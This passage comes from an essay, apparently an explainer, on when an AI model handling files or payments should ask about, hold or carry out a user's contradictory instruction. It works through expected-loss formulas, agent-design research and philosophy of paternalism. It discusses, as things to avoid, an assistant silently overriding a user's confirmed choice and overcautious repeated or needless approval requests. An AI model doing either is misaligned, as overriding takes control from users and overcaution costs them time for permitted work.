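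The saving depended on when the agent went wrong. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29 per cent for early errors and by 2 per cent for errors in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent for late ones. Every trial in the comparison contained an error, but at the accuracy the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have had none. Extra checks only add time to those runs, so the average saving would probably be smaller in practice.

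An executed slip spreads much like an agent's own error. If an assistant deletes the 2024 folder because of a user's slip, then rewrites the index and removes every link to the folder, the user has to repair the index and links as well as the folder. Time works less well as a measure of the harm from the deletion itself. Zhou and colleagues say their model leaves out the harm of permanently deleting a file, and suggest that even highly accurate agents might need mandatory checks before high-stakes actions.

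### When to ask

A question loses value as the assistant does work that depends on the answer. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by removing a detail from an agent's instructions and supplying it at a fixed point in the task. On one set of tasks, agents that learned the missing goal after 10 per cent of the work succeeded in at least one of three attempts in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 80 per cent for agents with full instructions and 40 per cent for agents that never learned the goal. The figure fell to 44 per cent when agents learned the goal halfway through, and after 70 per cent of the work the information no longer helped. Information about which data to use was still of some help until about the halfway point.

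Gulati and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the agent's earlier work depends on the missing detail, since a late answer can't undo actions already taken. Deleting a folder is a single action, so asking about it is as useful just before the deletion as it is earlier, but useless afterwards if the deletion is permanent. The assistant could finish the rest of the clear-out before asking, provided nothing else depends on the 2024 folder.

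Since the answer is equally useful now or later, the best time to ask is when the user can answer with the least effort. That will often be immediately, while she is at the keyboard and remembers what she typed. An hour later she may need more than half a minute to reconstruct what she was doing, or she may have gone home.

Sometimes it is better to wait before asking. Horvitz monitored when LookOut's users called up its scheduling service and found that they preferred to read the email first. The preferred delay grew with the length of the message and then levelled off. An assistant that notices a contradiction while the user is still typing should let her finish, since her next sentence may resolve it.

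The models that Gulati and colleagues tested didn't time their questions well. In 300 sessions where the models could choose whether to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These tests used incomplete instructions rather than contradictory ones, and newer models have since replaced all three.

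The assistant also needs a rule for when the user doesn't answer a question. LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want the service, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared without doing anything. Likewise, the assistant should leave the folder on the disk until the user replies.

### What the question should contain

"Are you sure?" is a poor question because it only prompts the user to recheck her latest instruction. If she believes she typed what she meant, she will say yes. She needs to see the earlier instruction she has overlooked. A better question would be: "An hour ago you asked me to keep the 2024 folder, and now you've asked me to delete it. Deletion is permanent. Should I delete it or keep it?"

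Quoting both instructions lets her see the contradiction. Also stating the consequence adds almost nothing to k, and it can correct a false belief, such as the one about a copy on the office server.

The answers offered to the user should name the actions. A bare "yes" is ambiguous after a question that mentions both keeping and deleting, and a typed reply such as "do not delete it" can lose its "not" as the original message did. Buttons marked "Delete 2024" and "Keep 2024" avoid both problems. Dong and colleagues also restrict their agent to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but because the agent can calculate a question's value only if it can list the possible answers.

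Two buttons aren't quite enough, because a user who typed 2024 but meant 2023 wants neither. A third button, "Delete a different folder", would let her correct the slip.

But each addition takes time to read. If a fuller explanation doubled k to one minute, the threshold for asking when there is a Trash would rise from 0.1 to 0.2, and the assistant would let more slips through. The question should therefore leave out the rest of the clear-out and the assistant's reasons for suspecting a slip.

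## How should stakes and reversibility move the threshold?

So far, we have assumed that executing a slip sets the user back 5 minutes if the disk has a Trash and 3,000 minutes if it doesn't. The first figure holds only if she always notices the missing folder before the Trash empties, and the second only if she never gets the folder back. Most deletions fall in between, so the assistant needs to assess stakes and reversibility separately. The *stakes* are what the user loses if the deletion stands. *Reversibility* is how easily, how completely and for how long she can undo it.

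Let L be the full loss, u the cost of undoing the deletion, and q the chance that she notices the slip and undoes it in time. Then

C_S = q × u + (1 − q) × L

In the folder example, L is 3,000 minutes and u is 5 minutes. At the base rate of 5 per cent, executing without asking is best only if 0.05 × C_S is less than the half minute a question takes, so C_S must be below 10 minutes. That requires q to be above 2,990 / 2,995, or about 99.8 per cent, which means the user must be able to recover the folder after all but about one slip in 600.

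| Slips caught in time (q) | C_S | Execute without asking when p is below | Best response at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 minutes | 0.1 | Execute |
| 99.8% | about 10 minutes | 0.05 | Execute or ask |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 0.014 | Ask |
| 90% | 305 minutes | 0.0016 | Ask |
| 0% | 3,000 minutes | 0.00017 | Ask |

Even if the Trash saves the folder 99 times out of 100, the hundredth case contributes 30 of the 35 minutes. Whether q reaches 99.8 per cent depends on details that a developer could easily overlook. If the Trash empties itself after 30 days, the user must look for the folder within that time to recover it, but she may not open that directory for months. The required q is lower when a slip is less likely. At p = 0.01, the assistant can delete without asking if she would catch 98.5 per cent of slips.

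Undoing a deletion may also leave some damage behind. Suppose the Trash restores the files but not the links colleagues use to open them, and repairing the links takes another 20 minutes. Then u is 25, and asking is better even if the user catches every slip.

A permanent deletion can be harmless when the stakes are low. If the folder contained only installation files that the user could download again in 8 minutes, deleting it permanently would have an expected loss of 0.4 minutes, slightly less than the time the question would take. Sunstein (2008) similarly notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but calls for no special precautions. He argues that irreversibility amplifies harms that are already serious, and that it is a matter of degree, since people can often restore damaged land if they pay enough.

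### A notice with an undo button

The assistant can raise q by telling the user immediately what it has done: "I've moved the 2024 folder to the Trash. An hour ago you asked me to keep it." An "Undo" button next to the notice also lowers u, because she doesn't have to search for the folder.

Suppose that she needs 3 seconds to read the notice and 30 seconds to undo the deletion, and that the notice alerts 80 per cent of users who slipped. If 99 per cent of the users it fails to alert would still find the problem in time, C_S falls from 35 minutes to about 7. The expected loss from executing is then 0.42 minutes, including the reading time, so a notice is now slightly better than a question. If only 90 per cent of them would find the problem in time, the notice would have to alert about 97 per cent of users who slipped to be better than a question. These figures may be optimistic, because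 a user who is too busy to read the notice may also be too busy to look for the folder.

A question takes every user half a minute, including the 95 per cent who meant what they wrote. A notice takes that group only 3 seconds and leaves most of the work to the users who slipped. But if the user doesn't respond, the folder stays on the disk after a question and in the Trash after a notice.

Interface designers have long preferred undo to confirmation. Raskin, in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, argues that people deleting their own work always need an undo. Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, would abolish confirmation boxes because programs show so many that people click through without paying attention. Their argument is strongest when people operate the software themselves and can see which folder has gone. A user who has handed the job to an assistant may not see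 what was deleted, so they need to be told about it as well as be able to undo it.

O'Reilly's *Let Users Undo Their Actions* adds that undo must be reliable, cover as many actions as possible and go back more than one step, or people won't trust it. Going back more than one step matters especially for an assistant, which may have taken many other actions by the time the user reads the notice.

### Keeping the option open

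Economists have studied a similar choice. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, independently worked out how the prospect of learning more should affect an irreversible decision. In Arrow and Fisher's example, the authorities must either preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. They can log a preserved forest later, but they can't restore a cleared one. If they might learn more about the forest's value in the meantime, preserving it has the added benefit of letting them decide again with better information. Economists call this benefit *option value*, or *quasi-option value*.

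The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a guide to valuing environmental policies, gives the example of a planner deciding whether to preserve a forest or convert it to farmland. If she waits, she learns whether the forest is valuable. She keeps it if it is, for a total benefit of 320, and converts it if it isn't, for 140. Committing now to preserving the forest forever also yields 320 in the good case, but only 60 in the bad one. Waiting is therefore at least as good as that commitment in both cases. It may or may not be better than converting the forest immediately, since the planner who waits goes without the first years' crops.

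If the assistant keeps the 2024 folder, the user can still delete it tomorrow, but a permanent deletion can't be undone. That is why a question about the folder is worth 14.25 minutes before the deletion and nothing afterwards. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested Henry's conclusion that a rational person who expects more information before later choices will take a more reversible position today. Their subjects' choices strongly supported it. An assistant that expects its user back in ten minutes has the same reason to postpone the deletion.

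Sunstein quotes three conditions that Fisher later set out for option value. The costs and benefits must be uncertain, there must be some prospect of reducing the uncertainty over time, and at least one alternative must be irreversible. The second condition matters because, as the OECD guide points out, delay gains nothing if no new information can resolve the uncertainty. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. An assistant that silently keeps the folder can't assume this, because the user thinks the folder is gone and has no reason to write again. The assistant has to ask her and then wait.

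A designer shouldn't add a bonus for option value to C_S. The 3,000 minutes already reflect that the loss is permanent, and comparing the expected losses from executing and asking already accounts for the benefit of learning before acting. Similarly, the OECD guide says analysts often treat quasi-option value as part of what a forest is worth, when it is really a reminder to include waiting among the alternatives.

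### When waiting is the irreversible choice

Suppose the user has told the assistant to pay an invoice and then writes "stop the payment", a few minutes before the bank sends it. If this is a slip (perhaps she meant another invoice) and the assistant stops the payment, she needs 5 minutes to set it up again. If she meant it and the payment goes out, she needs 3,000 minutes to recover the money. C_S is 5 and C_R is 3,000, so overriding a revision is now the worse error. If the assistant can't ask, the threshold is 3,000 / 3,005, or about 0.998, so it should stop the payment unless it is almost certain that she slipped.

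Asking first is risky here, because the bank won't wait for her answer. If there is a 10 per cent chance that she replies too late, then at p = 0.05 the expected loss from asking is

0.5 + 0.1 × 0.95 × 3,000 = 285.5 minutes

Stopping the payment has an expected loss of 0.25 minutes, so the assistant should stop it first and ask afterwards. It should do the same when the user says "don't send it", since an email left in drafts can still be sent an hour later.

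The threshold depends on which response makes the other impossible, regardless of which one requires the assistant to act. Doing nothing when in doubt would save the 2024 folder but lose the money, because the payment will go through irreversibly unless the assistant acts to stop it, perhaps by logging in to the bank and cancelling the transfer.

Sometimes both responses do lasting damage, as in Sunstein's example of climate policy. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, but a country can't recover the money it invests in cutting emissions. Sunstein quotes Fisher's conclusion that, in the abstract, it isn't clear whether these conditions favour investing sooner or later. Sunstein thinks waiting to learn makes sense only if very little is lost by delaying.

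The user who promised a client to erase the records by noon is in this position. If breaking the promise would set her back 3,000 minutes, as much as losing the folder by mistake, the threshold is 0.5. If the assistant can't reach her before noon, it should delete the folder at p = 0.05, because the expected loss is 150 minutes from deleting it and 2,850 minutes from keeping it. If she is likely to reply in time, it should ask.

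### Making actions easier to undo

A developer can also reduce the harm a slip does instead of moving the threshold, and in the earlier example this saves more time. With permanent deletion, the best guessing policy lost 10,300 minutes per 1,000 contradictions. If users could recover 99 per cent of wrongly deleted folders from a Trash, even an assistant that executed every instruction would lose only about 1,750.

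Different safeguards change different parts of the formula. A Trash folder raises q, as does an email program that holds each message for a minute before sending it. A nightly backup lowers L, since the user loses at most a day's changes and the time it takes to restore the copy. A dry run lists the files a command would delete but doesn't delete them, so she can spot a slip before it does any damage. But reading the list takes time, and for a single folder it takes her about as much time as answering a question.

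These safeguards inconvenience users who meant what they wrote. The user in the example is clearing out a disk, and a folder in the Trash still takes up space. If emptying the Trash takes her a minute, moving the folder there has an expected loss of 0.95 + 0.25 = 1.2 minutes, even if she catches every slip. Asking her once and then deleting the folder permanently would take only half a minute of her time. If a user has promised to erase the records, moving them to the Trash doesn't fulfill that promise. An email about a meeting that starts in thirty seconds also shouldn't be held for a minute.

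### When the user cannot be reached

If the user has gone home, the assistant can do the reversible part of the job and leave the irreversible part until she returns. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) recommend this kind of pause before an agent makes a binding commitment or a high-impact change that the user hasn't clearly approved. The agent prepares everything, states exactly what it will do and what will change, and waits for explicit approval. They also warn that an early irreversible action in a long task can restrict every later correction, which is a reason to put such actions last.

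In the folder example, the assistant could finish the rest of the clear-out, move the 2024 folder to a holding area on the same disk, and leave a message quoting both instructions. When the user returns, she can delete the folder or put it back with one click. The assistant should postpone any work that assumes the folder is gone, such as removing links to it.

Moving something to a holding area doesn't keep the deletion reversible if the area empties itself before the user can check it. If the user is on leave for six weeks and the Trash deletes its contents after 30 days, anything the assistant moves there will be gone before the user returns. The assistant should turn off the timer or use a different location.

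Staging also works for the payment. The assistant cancels the transfer and saves a completed payment form, so the user can send the money with one click if she didn't mean to stop it. When there is no way to keep both choices open, as with the noon deadline, the assistant has to use the single threshold for guessing.

### Sorting actions in advance

An assistant can't calculate q, u and L from scratch for every mouse click, so developers sort actions into classes. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files under a user's supervision. Before each action, a component called the action guard checks a label that the developer has given to that type of action:

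- *Always irreversible*, such as uploading a file. The guard asks the user to approve or reject the action.
- *Never irreversible*, such as scrolling a page. The action goes ahead.
- *Maybe irreversible*, such as clicking a button. A language model judges whether this particular action needs approval.

The middle class is necessary because one button may open a menu and another may place an order. Similarly, deleting a folder is reversible only if the disk has a Trash, so the command can't be labeled correctly without checking the disk.

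Mozannar and colleagues observed 12 people using the prototype. Six thought its requests for approval to add items to a shopping cart were unnecessary because the action was low-risk. Several wanted approval for payments, and one mentioned sending emails. The formula supports this distinction. A shopper can remove an item from the cart in seconds, and will probably see it again before paying, so u is small and q is close to 1.

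Three participants also found it excessive to have to approve a new plan right after they had asked for the change. Their complaint points to a gap in the labels, which cover only whether the user can undo an action, not how likely a slip is or how much harm it would do. An upload therefore triggers a request for approval even if the file is trivial and the user asked for the upload a moment ago.

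Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian would give a model less control over which actions need approval. They want developers to list each tool's high-impact actions in advance, because a model can misjudge what is sensitive and an attacker can trick it into treating a risky action as routine. This is safer against manipulation, but a fixed list will trigger approval requests for many harmless actions. They still use a separate model to judge whether the user has already approved an action. Whoever deploys the agent decides how strict that model should be, based on the risks and how much interruption users will tolerate.

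### Revisions in the middle of a task

An agent may already have acted on the earlier instruction when the later one arrives. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) presents a theory of what the agent should then undo and sorts actions into four classes.

| Class | How the agent can undo the action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | It has changed nothing, so there is nothing to undo | Reading a file |
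| Reversible | An opposite action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file |
| Compensable | Another action makes the result acceptable, at a cost | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | It can't, or only at a prohibitive cost | Deleting the only copy of some data |

("Idempotent" usually has a wider meaning, covering any action that has the same effect whether performed once or twice. "Read-only" would be clearer.)

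Their main conclusion is that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". However well an agent plans, it can't recall an email it has already sent. After a compensable action that conflicts with the new instruction, some loss is unavoidable, and after an irreversible one, the agent can't fully satisfy the instruction. Developers can reduce these losses only by changing the tools or by putting irreversible steps later in the task.

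The agent can still avoid undoing more than necessary. Zhai and colleagues propose that it search its record for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction. It returns to the point just before that action, undoes or compensates for everything after that point as far as possible, and continues from there. Going back less far would leave the conflict in place, while going back further would discard more useful work and could require more compensation. This argument depends on the assumptions that only compensable and irreversible actions can conflict with the new instruction and that the costs never fall as the agent goes further back.

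They tested the rule in 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3, using simulated tools for tasks such as planning an event. Another language model graded the results from 1 to 5. Agents that followed the rule scored 3.07 on average and discarded 0.78 completed steps per run. Agents that undid everything and started again scored 3.17, not a statistically significant difference, but discarded 11.41 steps. Agents that continued under the new instruction without undoing anything scored 2.78, and those that ignored it scored 1.99.

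The rule saved steps but not computation. Its runs used about 137,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), compared with 117,000 for starting again. The test may also have been easy. The agent discarded less than one step on average, which suggests that revisions usually arrived soon after the action they contradicted. In the run the researchers describe in detail, the agent kept its first eight steps and compensated for the ninth. If the conflict had been at step two, it would have had to undo nearly everything, as in a full restart.

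The theory also assumes that the user means every new instruction as written. In its detailed example, the user replaces an indoor dinner with an outdoor barbecue. If she meant that message for a different event, an agent that followed the rule might cancel a restaurant booking, pay a fee and then find that the table is no longer available. Undoing earlier work can itself be hard to reverse, so the agent should apply the threshold before it starts, and C_S should include what it would take to restore the old plan. While the agent waits for an answer, it should pause any steps that depend on the choice, since continuing with either plan makes the other harder to carry out.

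### Can an imagined loss justify any question?

The threshold for executing without asking is k / C_S, which approaches zero as C_S grows. This seems to let an assistant justify any question by imagining a large enough disaster. The 2024 folder might contain the only evidence that would win the user a lawsuit, and losing it might be a loss equivalent to 10 million minutes. The assistant would then have to ask at almost any value of p. It could imagine a similar disaster from renaming a file.

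L is an average over what a folder like this might contain. A disaster of 10 million minutes with a probability of one in 10 million adds only one minute to L. At a probability of one in 10,000 it would add 1,000 minutes, but the assistant would need some evidence for the higher figure, such as a lawyer's letter in the folder.

Disasters for which the assistant has no evidence give it no reason to choose between executing, asking and holding, because they count equally against all three. However unlikely a disaster from executing is, someone could imagine one large enough to outweigh its low probability, but they could do the same for holding or asking. A court may have ordered the user to erase the folder today, or the question may distract her while she is driving. Sunstein makes this objection to universal precaution in public policy, which he argues would forbid every possible step, including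 inaction.

The evidence usually sets limits on both L and p. The assistant can check how large the folder is, when the user last changed it and whether another copy exists. Rebuilding a folder rarely takes longer than creating it did, unless it contains something nobody can recreate, such as photographs or measurements. The 5 per cent figure for p applies to instructions that contradict earlier ones. If an instruction that contradicts nothing is a slip once in 10,000 times, even a permanent deletion has an expected loss of 0.3 minutes, less than the half minute a question takes.

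Evidence about rare disasters is often thin, so an assistant that relies on it may underestimate them. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues that people generally fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, and he supports special precautions against the worst cases. He adds that eliminating the worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves. For an assistant, a specific warning sign, such as a folder that belongs to a live customer database, should raise L considerably, which makes checking well worth half a minute. Without such a sign, the time spent on questions adds up. An assistant that asked about each of 200 actions a day would take 100 minutes of the user's time.

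## What does it cost to doubt a genuine change of mind?

So far, the figures for k and C_R count only the time the user spends on the folder, which is half a minute to answer a question and 15 minutes to discover an override and repeat the instruction. If she meant what she wrote, a question may also interrupt other work, delay the rest of the job, and make her feel that the assistant thinks she doesn't know her own mind. If the assistant silently overrides her, she also loses control over her own files.

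| Loss to a user who meant it | The assistant asks | The assistant silently keeps the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Time and interruption | Half a minute, plus getting back to other work | 15 minutes, whenever she finds out |
| Delay to the task | Until she answers | Until she notices, perhaps months later |
| Control over her own affairs | None, since she still decides | The assistant has decided, and she doesn't know it |
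| Insult | Usually slight | Greater, once she discovers it |

If the question interrupts her while she is writing something else, k should include the time she needs to find her place again. If there is a Trash, an interruption that adds 3.25 minutes brings k to its limit of 3.75 minutes and rules out asking altogether. If deletion is permanent and p = 0.05, the assistant should still ask unless k exceeds 14.25 minutes.

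Asking the user a question delays only the steps that depend on the answer. Suppose an export can't finish until deleting a folder frees some space. If the assistant holds off on the deletion, the user may come back from lunch to find the export stuck, and she will know why only if the assistant asked her about the folder.

A silent override also leaves her with a false belief, so she may assure a client that she has erased records that are still on the disk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* lists lying, threats of physical force, and withholding information that a person has a right to have as clear cases of interfering with autonomy.

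Offence is the hardest loss to measure in minutes, but we can calculate how large it must be to change the decision. Let i be the time that a user who meant what she wrote would give up to avoid the offence of being asked. The expected loss from asking is then k + (1 − p) × i. With permanent deletion and p = 0.05, executing has an expected loss of 150 minutes, so i would have to exceed 157 minutes before executing became better than asking. Hardly anyone resents a polite question that much. With a Trash, an i of only 13 seconds is enough to make executing better for the message full of typing errors (p about 0.14). Avoiding offence is therefore a good reason not to ask only when the action is recoverable.

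Loss of control belongs in C_R, which affects the choice between holding and asking. The threshold for executing without asking, k / C_S, doesn't contain C_R. If loss of control and insult raised C_R from 15 to 75 minutes, the assistant would execute without asking as often as before, but it would hold without asking only when p exceeded 0.993, up from 0.967. A designer who values the user's control highly should therefore make the assistant ask in cases where it would otherwise have held.

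### Mill's bridge and Feinberg's drunk

Philosophers have long discussed when paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good, is acceptable. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) imagines someone about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks a passer-by may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". If there is only a risk of harm, Mill thinks only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough, so others should warn him and let him cross. Mill makes exceptions for children, the delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to think properly.

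Silently keeping the folder is like seizing the man in Mill's example, and asking a question is like warning him. Mill allows force only when harm is certain and there is no time to give a warning. Neither condition holds when the user is at her keyboard and her instruction has a 5 per cent chance of being a slip.

Mill's discussion of poisons is a useful guide to what the assistant may say. He would let the law require a warning label, since a buyer can't wish not to know that the substance is poisonous. Likewise, a user can hardly object to learning that the deletion is permanent or that she asked for the opposite an hour ago. Mill opposes requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poison expensive for legitimate buyers and sometimes impossible to get. An assistant that made the user justify each deletion would impose a similar requirement. Mill allows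 the seller to ask what the poison is for and write down the answer, but his aim is to make murder harder to conceal, and a user who deletes her own folder threatens nobody.

In *Harm to Self*, Joel Feinberg (1986) turned the idea behind the bridge into a principle, usually called *soft paternalism*. The state may stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when a temporary intervention is necessary to find out whether it is voluntary. The test is whether the choice is truly the person's own, however unwise or dangerous it may be. *Hard paternalism*, which Feinberg rejects, would also overrule fully voluntary choices.

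In one of his examples, a drunk and ill-informed man agrees to a proposal that could do him serious harm. His agreement might not reflect what he would want when sober, so others may prevent the deal until they find out whether it does. The next morning, sober and fully informed, he agrees again. Nobody now has a soft-paternalist reason to stop him, although the proposal is just as dangerous.

The folder case has the same structure, except that the delay lasts half a minute instead of a night. The contradiction gives the assistant reason to suspect that the instruction isn't what the user wants, which justifies pausing to check. Once she has seen both instructions and chosen "Delete 2024", that reason is gone. If the assistant still keeps the folder because she might regret losing it, the assistant has moved from soft to hard paternalism. Feinberg was writing about what the law may do to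 citizens, and an assistant has much less power than a state, but it does control whether the folder gets deleted.

An assistant that always carries out the latest message resembles what Feinberg calls a hard anti-paternalist, someone who won't interfere with a dangerous choice even to find out how voluntary it is. This looks respectful, but when the instruction is a slip, the assistant destroys the folder even though the user never chose to destroy it.

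Permission to interfere while checking could also be too generous. Richard Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, called Feinberg's position "a very severe hedging" of the absolute ban that Mill meant to assert. Every message leaves some doubt, so an assistant could obstruct anything it liked and say it was only making sure. The threshold k / C_S limits this by ruling out questions when the suspected slip is too unlikely or too harmless. So does the word "temporary", because a question that will sit unanswered for six weeks has much the same effect as a refusal, unless the user learns that the assistant is waiting.

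### When a second question is justified

Suppose the user has seen both instructions and chosen "Delete 2024", and there is still a 1 in 100,000 chance that she slipped. Even if deletion is permanent, deleting the folder now has an expected loss of 0.03 minutes, far less than the half minute another question would take, so the assistant should delete it.

New evidence can justify a second question. Before the assistant has finished, she writes, "When you're done, send Anna the accounts from the 2024 folder." If such a request is a thousand times as likely from someone who answered wrongly as from someone who answered correctly, p rises to about 0.01 and the expected loss from deleting rises to 30 minutes. The assistant now has good reason to ask again, and it should mention the accounts because they are why it is asking.

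A fact she may not know also counts as new. The assistant might discover only after she answers that the folder contains the sole copy of her tax records. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, soft paternalism permits checking whether a person is acting voluntarily and knowledgeably, so it permits telling her about the records. The assistant's continued disapproval doesn't count as new, because it held the same opinion before it first asked and she has already responded to it.

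Repeated questions can also wear people down until they give up. Mill objected to taxing alcohol solely to make it harder to obtain, because such a tax differs only in degree from a ban and penalises people who can afford it for their tastes. Similarly, if a user has made up her mind to delete the folder, asking her a third and fourth time whether she is sure obstructs her and penalises her for her choice. It also teaches her to click without reading.

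### Does a question imply that the user chooses badly?

Some philosophers think paternalism is wrong because of what it expresses about the other person, which would make even harmless interference objectionable. Seana Shiffrin (2000), whom Groll (2012) quotes in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, argues that a paternalist need not be concerned with anyone's welfare. He need only act because he thinks he knows better than the other person, or could do better, in a matter over which she has authority. For Jonathan Quong (2011), paternalism involves a negative judgement about someone's ability to pursue her own interests effectively, and treating an adult this way denies her equal moral status.

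An assistant can ask about a possible slip without judging the user's choice. A waiter who repeats an order back to a customer isn't giving an opinion on whether she should have the fish. Nor does suspecting a slip imply that the user is incompetent, since skilled people slip too. The assistant asks the user because it is unsure what she meant and only she knows.

An override is harder to defend. Suppose the assistant is sure that the user meant 2023 and keeps the 2024 folder without telling her. It doesn't think poorly of her goals, and it may be right about what they are. But it has substituted its own reading of her message for hers, on a matter where she has authority, because it thinks it can carry out her intention better than her own words would. This closely fits Shiffrin's description of paternalism. Doubting what someone said can therefore become paternalistic in Shiffrin's sense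 when the assistant resolves the doubt itself, even if it never questioned the person's judgement.

An assistant can also ask for confirmation because it doubts the user's choice, even if it has little reason to think she misspoke. One way to detect this is to vary how sensible the instruction looks while keeping the evidence of a slip and the harm a slip would do the same. Suppose a user contradicts an earlier instruction by asking to send a donation to a charity the assistant approves of, and it sends the money without asking. After a similar contradiction, she asks to send the same sum to a psychic, and the assistant asks her to confirm. Unless donations to psychics are more often slips, the assistant is asking because it disapproves of her choice.

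The content of an instruction can be evidence of a slip. Few people want to delete the only photographs of their wedding, so an instruction to do that is more likely than most to contain an error. The assistant may use this when estimating p. But the unusual request is evidence only about whether the user meant it, so once she says she did, it gives the assistant no further reason to resist.

Turner (2023), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, disputes Quong's account as applied to the state. He argues that a state doesn't deny or diminish a citizen's moral status by acting on a justified negative judgement about her reasoning or willpower. If that is right, the offence lies mainly in unjustified or contemptuous judgements. But Turner's argument relies on the distance between state and citizen, so it may not apply to an assistant, which speaks to its user one to one.

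### The test for asymmetric paternalism

Economists have a test for policies that protect some people from their own errors while inconveniencing everyone else. Camerer and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed what they call *asymmetric paternalism*, meaning measures that greatly help people who make errors and do little or no harm to people who don't. Such a policy is worthwhile if

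p × B − (1 − p) × C − I + ΔΠ > 0

Here p is the share of people who would otherwise make the error, B is the net benefit to each of them, and C is the net cost to each person who wouldn't have erred. I is the cost of implementing the policy, and ΔΠ is the change in firms' profits.

Without the last two terms, the condition becomes p > C / (B + C). Replacing B with C_S and C with C_R gives the threshold for holding when the assistant can't ask. The condition also gives the threshold for asking. A question saves C_S − k minutes for a user who slipped and takes k minutes from a user who meant the change, so B is C_S − k, C is k, and the threshold is p > k / C_S.

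In the folder example, a policy of always asking about contradictions gains 0.05 × 2,999.5 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 149.5 minutes per contradiction if deletion is permanent. With a Trash, the gain is 0.05 × 4.5 − 0.95 × 0.5 = −0.25 minutes, so the policy fails the test. A policy of always holding passes under permanent deletion, with a gain of 150 − 14.25 minutes. But it delays 95 per cent of users by 15 minutes and denies them the final say, which is hard to call little or no harm. The designer therefore has to consider C on its own as well as the total.

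The terms differ in two other ways. For Camerer and colleagues, p describes a population, because lawmakers can't examine each customer, whereas the assistant can revise p for each message. Their formula also includes firms' profits, which C_S, C_R and k leave out. A developer might lose customers who find the questions annoying. A regulator could reasonably count that loss, but an assistant that did so would no longer be deciding purely on the user's behalf.

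One of their examples is the cooling-off period. In the United States, buyers have three days to cancel many purchases from door-to-door sellers, and sellers must tell them about this right. A buyer who gave in to a persuasive salesman can get her money back, and one who is happy with the purchase doesn't have to do anything. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) explains that a waiting period instead puts the delay between the choice and the action. Everyone has to wait, including people who were certain from the start. Several US states impose waiting periods on people buying guns, and many jurisdictions impose them for decisions such as sterilisation, marriage and divorce.

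For the folder, a Trash works like a cooling-off period, and a delay before permanent deletion works like a waiting period. Both would help less with slips than with impulsive purchases, because a buyer's excitement fades within three days, but something has to bring a slip to the user's attention. The assistant's notice with an undo button, like the seller's duty to inform the buyer, therefore matters more for slips than the delay does.

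### Can the user's final say be a number?

If we compare losses in minutes, a natural step is to value the user's control in minutes too and add that to C_R. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can do this by counting autonomy among the things that make a life go well. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson argues that the principled case against overruling voluntary choices fails, even for people who accept a right to self-determination. He presents this as a step towards the view that paternalism can be acceptable and sometimes required.

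Once the user's control has a value in minutes, the assistant can weigh it against the harm of an unwise revision, which the threshold rule has so far counted as zero. Suppose the user has seen both instructions and confirmed that she wants the folder permanently deleted. The assistant accepts that she means it, but estimates a one in five chance that she will later need the files and lose 3,000 minutes rebuilding them. The expected loss from deleting is therefore 600 minutes. The loss from keeping the folder is 15 minutes of her time plus A, the value in minutes assigned to overruling her. The assistant keeps the folder if A is 500 and deletes it if A is 700.

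Others treat her final say as a constraint that no expected benefit can outweigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Kantian views as often absolute on this point, because refusing to let an adult make her own decisions treats her merely as a means to her own good. On these views, the assistant must delete the folder regardless of A and the expected loss.

Groll explains the difference with two hospital patients who refuse a feeding tube. Bob understands the risks and benefits and is competent to decide. Carl is confused, holds conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor and can't properly grasp what is at stake. Someone deciding for Carl should consider his refusal because ignoring it might traumatise him, or because having some say is good for him. These reasons may even outweigh all the others, and Groll then calls Carl's will *substantially decisive*. He calls Bob's will *structurally decisive*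 because it works like an order from someone entitled to give it, so what is good for Bob no longer bears on the doctor's decision.

Groll therefore concludes that a doctor who weighs Bob's refusal against his health, and finds that the refusal slightly outweighs it, has failed to respect him, even though she does what he wants because he wants it. The same criticism would apply to the assistant with A set at 700. It deletes the folder as instructed, but only because the figures happened to favour the user, as if she were Carl. It would have refused if the estimate of regret had been somewhat higher.

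A designer can't represent the constraint simply by making A enormous. Suppose A is a million minutes and the assistant has to guess. The threshold for holding becomes 1,000,015 / 1,003,015, or about 0.997, so the assistant would permanently delete the folder even if it were 99 per cent sure that she had slipped and didn't want it deleted. The constraint has to apply after the assistant has found out what she wants, which it must do from evidence. Groll contrasts claims of fact, which deserve less belief as the evidence against them mounts, with a competent person's demands, which don't lose their force because following them would do that person no good. Here, "she meant 2024" is a claim of fact, while "delete 2024" is a demand once the assistant knows that she means it.

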